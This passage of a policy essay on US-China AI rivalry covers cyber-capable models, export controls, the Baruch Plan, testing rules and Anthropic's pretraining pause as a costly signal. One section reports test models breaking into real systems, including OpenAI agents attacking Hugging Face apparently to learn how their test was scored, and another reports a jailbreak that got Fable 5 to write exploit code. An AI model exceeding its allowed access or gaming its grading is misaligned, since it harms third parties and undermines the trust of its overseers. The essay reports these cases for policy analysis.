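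Chinese officials were worried too, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg in August. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports these people as saying that officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that Beijing was drawing up possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first, but had no immediate plan to impose them.

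In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a dangerous improvement in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China. Chen also didn't mention China's own hacking. Cary and Del Rosso say his ministry receives reports of software flaws.

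Chen feared what the models could do, and American officials could hardly disagree, since Anthropic had said much the same when it refused to release Mythos. Keeping the model from China was a reasonable precaution after Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the company's coding tool in attacks in 2025. But a programme that helps organisations in more than 15 countries and excludes China gives Beijing little assurance that the model won't be used against it. Curi and Caputo reported that Washington issued an order in June cutting off foreigners' access to two later Anthropic models, which reduced that assurance further.

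### Tests that measure attack power

Dangerous-capability evaluations are especially hard for a rival to classify as defensive or offensive, because evaluators have to find out how well a model can attack. An assessment that The Next Web cites found that Mythos wrote working attack code on the first attempt more than 83% of the time. A bank's security staff would take that result as a warning to fix their software, while a foreign army could take it as a measure of American strength.

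Evaluators can also let a model attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In a hypothetical case, a government institute in a country allied with the United States builds a range that imitates a well-secured company's network. The institute switches off the safeguards of a new American model, which then breaks in without human help in every run, for about $200 each time.

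The result would help the institute warn the public and help the developer decide how widely to release the model. A Chinese military planner would learn from the same result that an American company has a model that can break into a well-secured network for little money. The planner would also learn that an allied government has already used the model without its safeguards, as an attacker would want to.

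The planner could also overestimate the danger. If nobody was defending the simulated network, the test would not show how well the model would do against a real power company, whose staff might notice an intruder. But a cautious planner would probably assume that the next model will succeed against a defended network too.

Evaluators can reveal less about their methods. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) thinks the US and China could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, while withholding specialist knowledge, for instance about biology, and the prompts that get sensitive information out of a model. That protects the methods, but a model's test score alone is enough to frighten a rival. Hiding the score would not necessarily reassure the rival either, because it would then have to guess.

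### When a test reaches the real world

Between July and September 2026, several American companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did. In the largest incident disclosed by any of the companies, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR found in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' test was scored. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered other companies'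 systems.

None of these accounts describes a government operation, but a rival would have trouble knowing that at the time, especially if the system belonged to a Chinese bank or power company. Governments have misread simpler events. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

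In 1998, identifying the culprit was enough to solve the puzzle. It would not be enough after a runaway AI test, because an investigator could correctly trace the intrusion to an American company's servers and still be wrong about why it happened. If the company explained that its model was trying to find out how it is graded, that would sound like a poor excuse even if it were true.

A quick explanation helps a lot if a guilty party would rarely give it. Suppose a Chinese investigator thinks an intrusion from such servers is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate operation. The investigator expects the company to come forward within days, with full records, after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate operations. If the company does so, the estimated chance of an accident rises from 50% to 89%. If it stays silent, the estimate falls to 18%. The figures are invented, but they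 illustrate how much silence could hurt an innocent company.

Publicly known accidents also make it easier to pass off a deliberate operation as an accident. If the investigator believed that 40% of deliberate operations would come with the same apology and convincing records, an apology would raise the estimated chance of an accident only to 67%. Records that outsiders can check are therefore more useful than a fast statement, although a company may be reluctant to show a foreign government how its unreleased models behave. The direct channel for serious incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in November could deliver the explanation faster, but would not by itself make it believable.

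### How each side has judged the other's technology

Research on how the two governments interpret each other mostly concerns the difference between military and civilian technology, which is not quite the same as the difference between offensive and defensive technology. A missile shield is military but defensive, while a commercial model can help with an attack. But an outsider faces a similar problem in drawing either distinction, because the technology looks the same whatever its owner plans to do with it.

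Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that people have paid too much attention to the technology itself. American officials have worried far less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress, although a chip can serve an army in either place. Kot thinks these officials also look at the company that has the technology and at its country. They ask how much the company sells to the armed forces and whether the state can tell it what to do. They also ask how closely the country's civilian and military industries work together and how far business is subordinate to government.

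He tests this on American export controls against China since 1950.

| Period | How Chinese industry looked from Washington | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Under Mao** | State, business and army were hard to tell apart | Total embargo until 1971 |
| **Under Deng, Jiang and Hu** | Private companies were growing and many arms factories had turned to civilian goods | Gradual relaxation |
| **Under Xi** | The government was drawing private companies into military work | Growing restrictions, then limits on the whole country |

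American officials once tried to separate civilian buyers in China from military ones. Rules from 1996 let civilian buyers import, without special permission, computers more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could. As late as 2020, 97.9% of the controlled dual-use goods that American companies sold to China did not need a licence. This system later broke down. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the main American blacklist for supplying the military rose from 132 to 712. In October 2022, the United States stopped relying on lists of suspect buyers and restricted advanced chips for all of China.

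The judgements about individual companies were often shaky. The phone maker Xiaomi and Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, both sued over being on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and the Pentagon removed them without a ruling. Some analysts suspected it wanted to avoid revealing secret evidence in court. An outsider could not tell whether the evidence was weak or merely classified.

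Kot acknowledges that he studied only one country's view of one other country, and that hostility could explain both the restrictions and the belief that China's industries form a single system. In the 1950s the United States was so hostile to China that it treated any trade as help for the Chinese army. In the 1980s it was helping that army as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it didn't need to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Kot suggests comparing two periods of equal hostility in which Chinese industry looked different, but concedes that such periods may not exist.

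He also gives an older example that supports the sceptics. The 1909 Declaration of London sorted wartime cargo into goods used only for war, goods with both military and civilian uses, and goods rarely used in war. Governments dropped these distinctions as soon as the world wars began. Governments hostile enough to treat food as a weapon can also treat a tool for repairing software as one.

Kot did not study how China judges American industry, but he suspects that Chinese strategists have long seen the American civilian and military sectors as closely linked. Anthropic would give them mixed evidence, since the NSA tested its model early but Curi and Caputo reported that the company was also on a Pentagon blacklist. Americans express less doubt that China's sectors are linked. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between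 state, military and private business.

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Jinghan Zeng (2025) argues that OpenAI's chatbot made people in China fear that the country was falling behind and that the chatbot would threaten the official ideology and the government's hold on power. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI and speeding up its own development of it. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then made Americans anxious in turn. Nobody had designed ChatGPT to attack China, which suggests that a rival can feel threatened by a product with no military purpose. The fear about ideology also had a real basis, because a chatbot that answers political questions freely makes censorship harder, whatever its makers intended.

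Zeng's companion study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, many by officers and defence engineers. The most cited and most downloaded article was about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go in 2016. Its authors thought the program could transform military decision-making. Chinese strategists paid close attention to two White House papers on AI from the same year, and took them as signs that AI was becoming an American national strategy. One of the papers listed the safety and security of AI systems among its seven priorities. China published its own national plan in 2017, with military uses among its aims.

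The study shows that Chinese military writers looked for military uses in civilian American work. It cannot show how common this was in China generally, because Zeng selected articles with the word "military" in the title. A few of them warned the army against adopting AI based on vague hopes.

### Doctrine, deployment and secrecy

A government that cannot judge the technology can still look at what the other side writes, where it uses its tools and what it hides. American agencies did this in February 2024, when they reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. They argued that these targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt the systems in a crisis. Beijing denied involvement, but the inference was good, because water companies hold few secrets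 that would justify years of spying.

Doctrine is less helpful for telling defence from offence. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a strategy of "defending forward", which means stopping hackers at the source, often in foreign networks. The stated aim of defence may reassure an American reader, but a Chinese reader learns that American defenders plan to operate on other people's computers, as Buchanan's argument would predict. Zhou's speech at least removed some doubt about his own tool, though he was speaking for a company, not the Chinese army.

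A rival can't tell from secrecy alone whether AI work is defensive or offensive. Anthropic had to keep its list of flaws secret to stop criminals from using it, but an intelligence agency that planned to exploit the flaws would have kept it secret too. Secrecy also makes outsiders imagine the worst. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says China may well have excellent models that it keeps private. He offers no evidence of such models, though no evidence could easily rule them out.

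These kinds of evidence differ mainly in how easily a state with hostile aims could imitate a peaceful one.

| What a rival can look at | Points towards defence | Points towards attack | How easily a hostile state could look peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repairs** | Makers fix reported flaws quickly | Known flaws stay open for no good reason | Easily, by keeping back a few |
| **Users** | Hospitals, utilities and software makers | Military hacking units | Fairly easily, since both can use the same model |
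| **Published doctrine** | A promise not to attack civilian systems | Plans to disrupt them | Very easily |
| **Places where intruders turn up** | Computers that hackers work from | Water and power systems | With difficulty, because it has to enter the systems it wants to disrupt |

The most reliable evidence in the table is also the hardest to collect, because a government has to catch the intruders first. It also comes late, since the preparations for an attack may be nearly complete by the time someone finds foreign tools in a power station. Watching who uses a model and how quickly the flaws get fixed provides weaker evidence, but early enough to influence a decision.

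A country that judges its rival's intentions correctly may still feel threatened. An article in China-US Focus argues that the military rivalry in AI is worse than a security dilemma because neither the United States nor China wants merely to preserve the status quo. If that is right, better evidence about their intentions would confirm some of the fears on both sides.

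## Do rules proposed by the leader preserve its lead?

Even a Chinese official who was sure that Washington meant well would have to work out how a proposed rule would affect China's position. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua complained that a joint slowdown suits a leader whose rivals are catching up. That is true of only some rules, depending mostly on how they work.

Suppose one number could measure AI capability. The leader is at 100 and gains 1 point a month, while the follower is at 92 and gains 1.5.

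| Rule | Leader's gain per month | Follower's gain per month | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 1 | 1.5 | After 16 months, at 116 |
| **Both freeze at once** | 0 | 0 | Never, and the gap stays at 8 |
| **Both accept a ceiling of 110** | 1, up to the ceiling | 1.5, up to the ceiling | After 12 months, at 110 |
| **Only the leader pauses** | 0 | 1.5 | After about 5 months, at 100 |
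| **The leader pauses and export controls slow the follower** | 0 | 0.5 | After 16 months, at 100 |

A government could defend any of the policies in the last four rows as a safety measure, but they affect the lead differently. The follower catches up in about five months if only the leader pauses, and never catches up if both freeze.

A ceiling affects the follower very differently from a freeze. With the ceiling, the leader stops at 110 after 10 months, and the follower, by then only 3 points behind, reaches 110 two months later. The leader gives up only four months of being ahead, because without the ceiling the follower would have caught up after 16 months. In return, neither country goes beyond 110.

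A leader that expects its lead to grow would expect to lose much more under the same ceiling. If the follower gained only 0.8 points a month, it would never catch up in an unrestricted race, but it would draw level after about 22 months under the ceiling. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a ceiling, because each has its own estimate of which side is advancing faster.

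The last row resembles Amodei's combination of an American slowdown and chip controls. The follower takes as long to catch up as it would in an open race, but the two countries meet at 100 instead of 116, which is the safety benefit. But if the leader keeps the controls and never pauses, its lead doubles to 16 points over the same 16 months. The follower has to judge the controls before it knows whether the leader will pause.

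In these figures, the follower's speed does not depend on the leader, but Chinese companies learn partly from American models. The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could therefore slow progress worldwide without a treaty. If copying accounted for two-thirds of the follower's progress, the follower could still close the gap during a pause by copying models the leader had already released. But once it caught up at 100, it would have nothing left to copy and would advance only 0.5 points a month. mtslive calls the idea speculation and notes that American laboratories have adopted several Chinese techniques. mtslive also points out that companies could publish new capabilities more slowly while progressing almost as fast in private. A rival that saw a pause in releases would then not know how large the real lead was.

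### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working and punishments for violators were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its know-how. Under the plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

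The Baruch Plan would have left no country with atomic bombs, so on paper it abolished the American lead. Moscow objected to the order of the steps. Under Baruch's proposal, one of the international authority's first tasks would be a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, while the United States would give up its bombs only after controls were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start, and the United States could then have withdrawn having given up very little.

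Henry Wallace, President Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. By his account, Washington wanted Moscow to disclose this information before Washington decided whether to continue.

The order of steps matters even if both governments are sincere. Suppose an agreement has four stages, with the follower making its main concession in the first and the leader in the last. If each of the first three stages has an 80% chance of succeeding, the follower makes its concession with only about a 51% chance that the agreement will reach the stage where the leader makes its own.

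Soviet officials had other reasons to distrust the plan. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be American, since the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Inspectors could also have located Soviet plants for an attack, and several American generals then favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the plan was a way to keep the American monopoly.

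The Soviet counter-proposal was just as lopsided. Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko called for a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months of a treaty taking effect. Moscow would keep its veto, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have lost its bombs almost immediately, with little protection against a secret Soviet programme. Such a programme already existed, as Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945 (David Holloway, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center).

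Skobeltsyn warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Stalin then let Molotov propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the dispute was about sequence, since Washington wanted controls before it reduced its arsenal and Moscow wanted the bomb banned before serious talks. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from going further.

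American conventional forces were going home, and US officials feared the Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. These officials therefore did not see their country as simply the stronger side. The bomb made up for its weakness in conventional forces. When the leader in one technology is behind in something else, its lead can look excessive to the follower but barely sufficient to the leader.

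Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. He had toughened an earlier plan by a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, perhaps to protect the United States against Soviet cheating or to leave more of the industry to private companies. Vanity probably played a part, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. At least one historian has suggested that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda and expected the Soviets to reject it.

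Most historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any international control, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail and that better drafting would probably not have saved them. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The episode shows how a leader's offer can look like a plan to stay ahead, but it is weak evidence that a fairer order of steps would have produced a treaty.

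In the earlier plan, Acheson and Lilienthal's group wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state would face a rival holding all of them if the agreement collapsed. Baruch kept this idea. If an AI agreement included shared data centres, placing some in each country would give similar protection.

### What chip controls were meant to do

When the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it said that China used advanced chips to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to commit human rights abuses. The stated policy also had a broader aim, which was to preserve the American lead. Weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States was once content to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies, but that in advanced chips it now had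 to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, traces how the rules grew. Washington later changed the performance limits for chips, added many more Chinese companies and restricted more chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules. This was a discouraging precedent for a follower, because meeting the limit had led to a lower one.

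Washington has also loosened its export controls. It reversed the H20 ban that summer, and in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue. Allowing the sale of a chip in return for a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chip endangers American security. By July 2026 the Commerce Department's export bureau had gone nine months without adding anyone to its main blacklist, the longest gap since 2008, according to a think-tank count reported by S&P Global (2026).

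### Did they slow China or spur it on?

The best-known evidence that the controls work comes from companies and officials who want to keep them. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures show how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, but they exaggerate the gap between the US and China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use chips from other makers, rent computers abroad and buy smuggled processors. Huawei's output could also be growing even as it falls relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia tripled its production and Huawei increased its own by half, Huawei's output would drop from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's.

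Chinese executives provide more persuasive evidence. Several have said a chip shortage is the main limit on their models, and one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". They have a reason to say this because they want to buy more chips, but they are also admitting a weakness to customers and investors. China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

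Critics point to what China has achieved anyway. The Cairo Review describes Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China and the success of DeepSeek, whose models surprised American developers in late 2024 and early 2025. But DeepSeek's success shows only that good engineers can do a lot with limited computing power, not how much they would have done with more. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as many chips as it wanted.

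The controls can slow China for years and still strengthen it in the end. Suppose controls hold the follower from the first example to 0.5 points a month for two years while it builds its own chip industry. From then on it gains 2 points a month, faster than before the controls.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap after 24 months** | The follower is 4 points ahead | The follower is 20 points behind |
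| **Follower draws level** | After 16 months | After 44 months |
| **Follower becomes stronger than it would have been without controls** | – | After 72 months |

In this example the controls delay the follower by more than two years and backfire only after six. Amodei expects the next three to five years to matter most, so he could accept everything the critics say about substitution and still support the controls. Someone who thinks the contest will last for decades should give much more weight to the new chip industry. The result depends on how quickly China can replace foreign chips, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it was not yet close to doing so.

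The controls also do economic harm outside the race. The Cairo Review estimates the long-run damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals. The essay also predicted that American policy would block any international system for AI safety. That was too strong if it meant all cooperation, because the two governments agreed in November 2026 to set up a channel for serious incidents, though they have not agreed to limit what either may build.

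### Testing duties and who pays for them

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to pick them out before anyone has tested them. Many use a compute threshold, an amount of training calculation above which the rules apply. As a rule of thumb, each token (a small piece of text) in the training material takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

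The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University point out that Anthropic supported the California law.

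Thresholds this high exempt nearly all the small developers that Yao and Guo worry about, and their paper gives no cost figures. A threshold can even favour the follower. DeepSeek's V3 model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token it processes and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold. Chip controls gave Chinese developers a reason to use less computing power, and a safety law based on computing power may not cover the models they build that way.

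Direct evidence on the cost of testing frontier models is scarce. The nearest good evidence comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when the European Union's data protection rules took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose 17%. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising. A safety law could plausibly help large AI companies in the same way, if customers come to regard them as the safe choice.

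Anthropic's safety work before it released Fable 5 in June 2026 shows some of the costs. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, outside companies and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before release. A small company could not easily do that, though it would also rarely have a model that needed it.

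Rules can also weaken a leader by delaying its releases. An executive order of June 2026 set out a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the American government access to a model up to 30 days before release. If every American company waited the full 30 days and no Chinese company did, a six-month lead in released models would shrink to five months. A follower has good reason to welcome rules like this, since the leader would bear the delay for the safety of everyone who uses its models.

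### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models seems at first to refute the charge that such rules entrench the leader, because it hurt the leading company in the leading country. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday, received the order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, and disabled them for everyone as a result. The order included no detailed explanation of the security concern.

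Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what caused the alarm. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If these tests are right, the order kept Chinese users away from an American model because of something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

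The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, covered organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners in defensive work. Although the order had applied to an American company, American users were the first to regain the more powerful model.

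In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Anonymous sources said the government had feared that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but officials have not confirmed this. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a lot of computing power. A company with less money would have struggled to offer as much.

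Anthropic had wanted the government to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it got a private letter instead. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through. He added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary scheme. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

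A foreign government has even less reason than Meeks to be satisfied, because it cannot read a private letter in advance, plan around it or appeal it. The order showed that foreigners, including allies, could lose access to a leading American model within hours, but not that Washington uses safety rules to stay ahead, since the United States also damaged its own industry for 19 days.

The order also led the largest companies to start writing a common standard. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them and how easy they are to find. Large companies could write such a standard to suit themselves. The first criterion should limit that risk, because a jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available models can already do the same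 thing. The standard would therefore be strictest for developers near the frontier and more lenient for followers whose models offered nothing new.

### Terms a follower could accept

A follower can judge a proposed rule by whom it binds, who gives something up first, who checks compliance, and what the follower gets in return.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who gives something up first | Who checks | What the follower gets |
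|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | All countries | The follower | An international authority | Help with peaceful uses, and an end to American bombs at a late stage |
| **Gromyko's plan** | All countries | The leader | At first nobody, later bodies under the Security Council | An early end to American bombs |
| **American chip controls** | The follower | The follower | The leader | Nothing |
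| **Tests above a compute threshold** | Developers of large models in one market | Whoever reaches the threshold first, usually the leader | A regulator or outside testers | Safer foreign models, and some time if the leader waits |
| **The June 2026 order** | One American company and its foreign users | The company | The leader's government | Nothing |
| **Common ceiling** | Both countries | The leader, which reaches it first | Inspectors both sides accept | Equal models |

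A rule can bind everyone and still be unfair, as the Baruch Plan showed. But a rule written by the leader doesn't necessarily entrench its lead. For example, a common ceiling proposed by Washington would help China more than a freeze proposed by Beijing, at least while China was behind.

A ceiling would still seriously worry the follower, because it makes the countries' models equal but not their chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, by tightening its controls, the United States could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. If the ceiling ended suddenly, the country with more chips could use them to rush ahead. The follower would therefore want to know who could raise or end the ceiling, and would be safer if doing so required both sides' consent or long notice.

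Chips are also the most valuable thing the leader could offer in return. If chip controls held the follower to 0.5 points a month, it would need 36 months to reach a ceiling of 110, compared with 12 months without them. Lifting the controls in exchange for accepting the ceiling would save the follower two years. The leader's main risk is that the follower would use the additional chips to secretly exceed the ceiling.

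The two sides could reduce that risk by trading in smaller steps. Suppose the leader eased its controls after six months of successful inspections and lifted them after twelve. The follower would gain 1 point a month after the first step and 1.5 after the second. It would catch up after 18 months. The leader could stop if an inspection failed, and the follower would not have to open all its data centres before it received any chips.

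## Can signals and talks reassure a rival?

Trading chips for inspections in small steps works only if each government expects the other to carry out the next step. A promise does little to create that expectation, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state can strengthen that belief more with a costly signal than with a promise. A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because it requires a sacrifice that a state with other aims would not make.

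### The right price for a signal

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. It pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, so it gave up little by pausing.

Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 was harder to dismiss. He announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An invasion of Western Europe would have needed those units, so a leader planning one would hardly have sent them home. Kydd credits such acts with much of the growth in Western trust at the end of the Cold War.

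A signal can also require too great a sacrifice. Suppose a state can pause its AI development alone for as long as it likes, and a rival that finds the pause convincing will pause too. A peaceful state values that result at 10 and loses 1 for every month it pauses alone. An ambitious state values it at 12, because it would use the rival's pause to pull ahead, but lost time hurts it more, so it loses 3 a month. The ambitious state would therefore pause for up to 4 months to deceive its rival, and the peaceful state would pause for up to 10.

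A pause reassures a rival only if it lasts between 4 and 10 months. A shorter pause is unconvincing because both kinds of state would make it, while a longer one would be convincing but even a peaceful state would refuse to make it. If there is just an even chance that a convinced rival will respond, the range falls to between 2 and 5 months. So a state that expects little in return can still signal with a shorter pause.

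Signals fail when a state has too much to gain from deception. If pulling ahead were worth 36 to the ambitious state, it would pause for up to 12 months to get the chance, which is longer than the peaceful state would pause. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive are in effect assuming that pulling ahead is worth a very large amount, so by their reasoning, no pause that a careful government could accept would prove much without inspections.

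### Anthropic's six weeks

The most discussed recent candidate for a costly signal came from Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed up Amodei's September essay with proposals for a law and a list of things the company was already doing. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives the main reasons as better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The passage adds that no incident had prompted the decision.

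As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed about how much the delay would slow AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, used its model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thought this was slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because research continues in the meantime, so the model that starts training in January can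 benefit from what Anthropic learns in November and December.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law, the group estimates delays of about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

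The two ways of counting the delay give very different results. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size, while three days is less than 2%. A company can lose six weeks of sales to an American competitor and still lose almost none of its country's lead over China. Beijing could therefore see the delay as trivial even if OpenAI sees it as a real sacrifice.

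Even the commercial cost is uncertain. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have liked the lower risk of an accident or a lawsuit, but they evidently did not think the company had given up its position.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post argued over whether the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway, which is close to the American complaint about Gorbachev's test ban. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay. A third pointed to sacrifices that are harder to explain away, above all moving researchers from capabilities to safety. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026) reports that more than 100 were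 moved.

The third reader also suspected that Anthropic could slow down because Chinese companies had started to fall behind once copying American models became harder. If so, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race. A second postponement in January, with a competitor about to overtake it, would be much better evidence. Amodei has said that he will wait longer if the work is not ready.

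Outsiders would also need to be able to check. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast over the past year, mostly because the company used its own AI in research. But Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR considered important, calling it commercially sensitive, as 凤凰网科技 told its Chinese readers. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators with roughly the same access as its employees. Their reports could eventually do more to convince a sceptic than the delay itself, if the company lets them publish what they find.

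### Can a company speak for a country?

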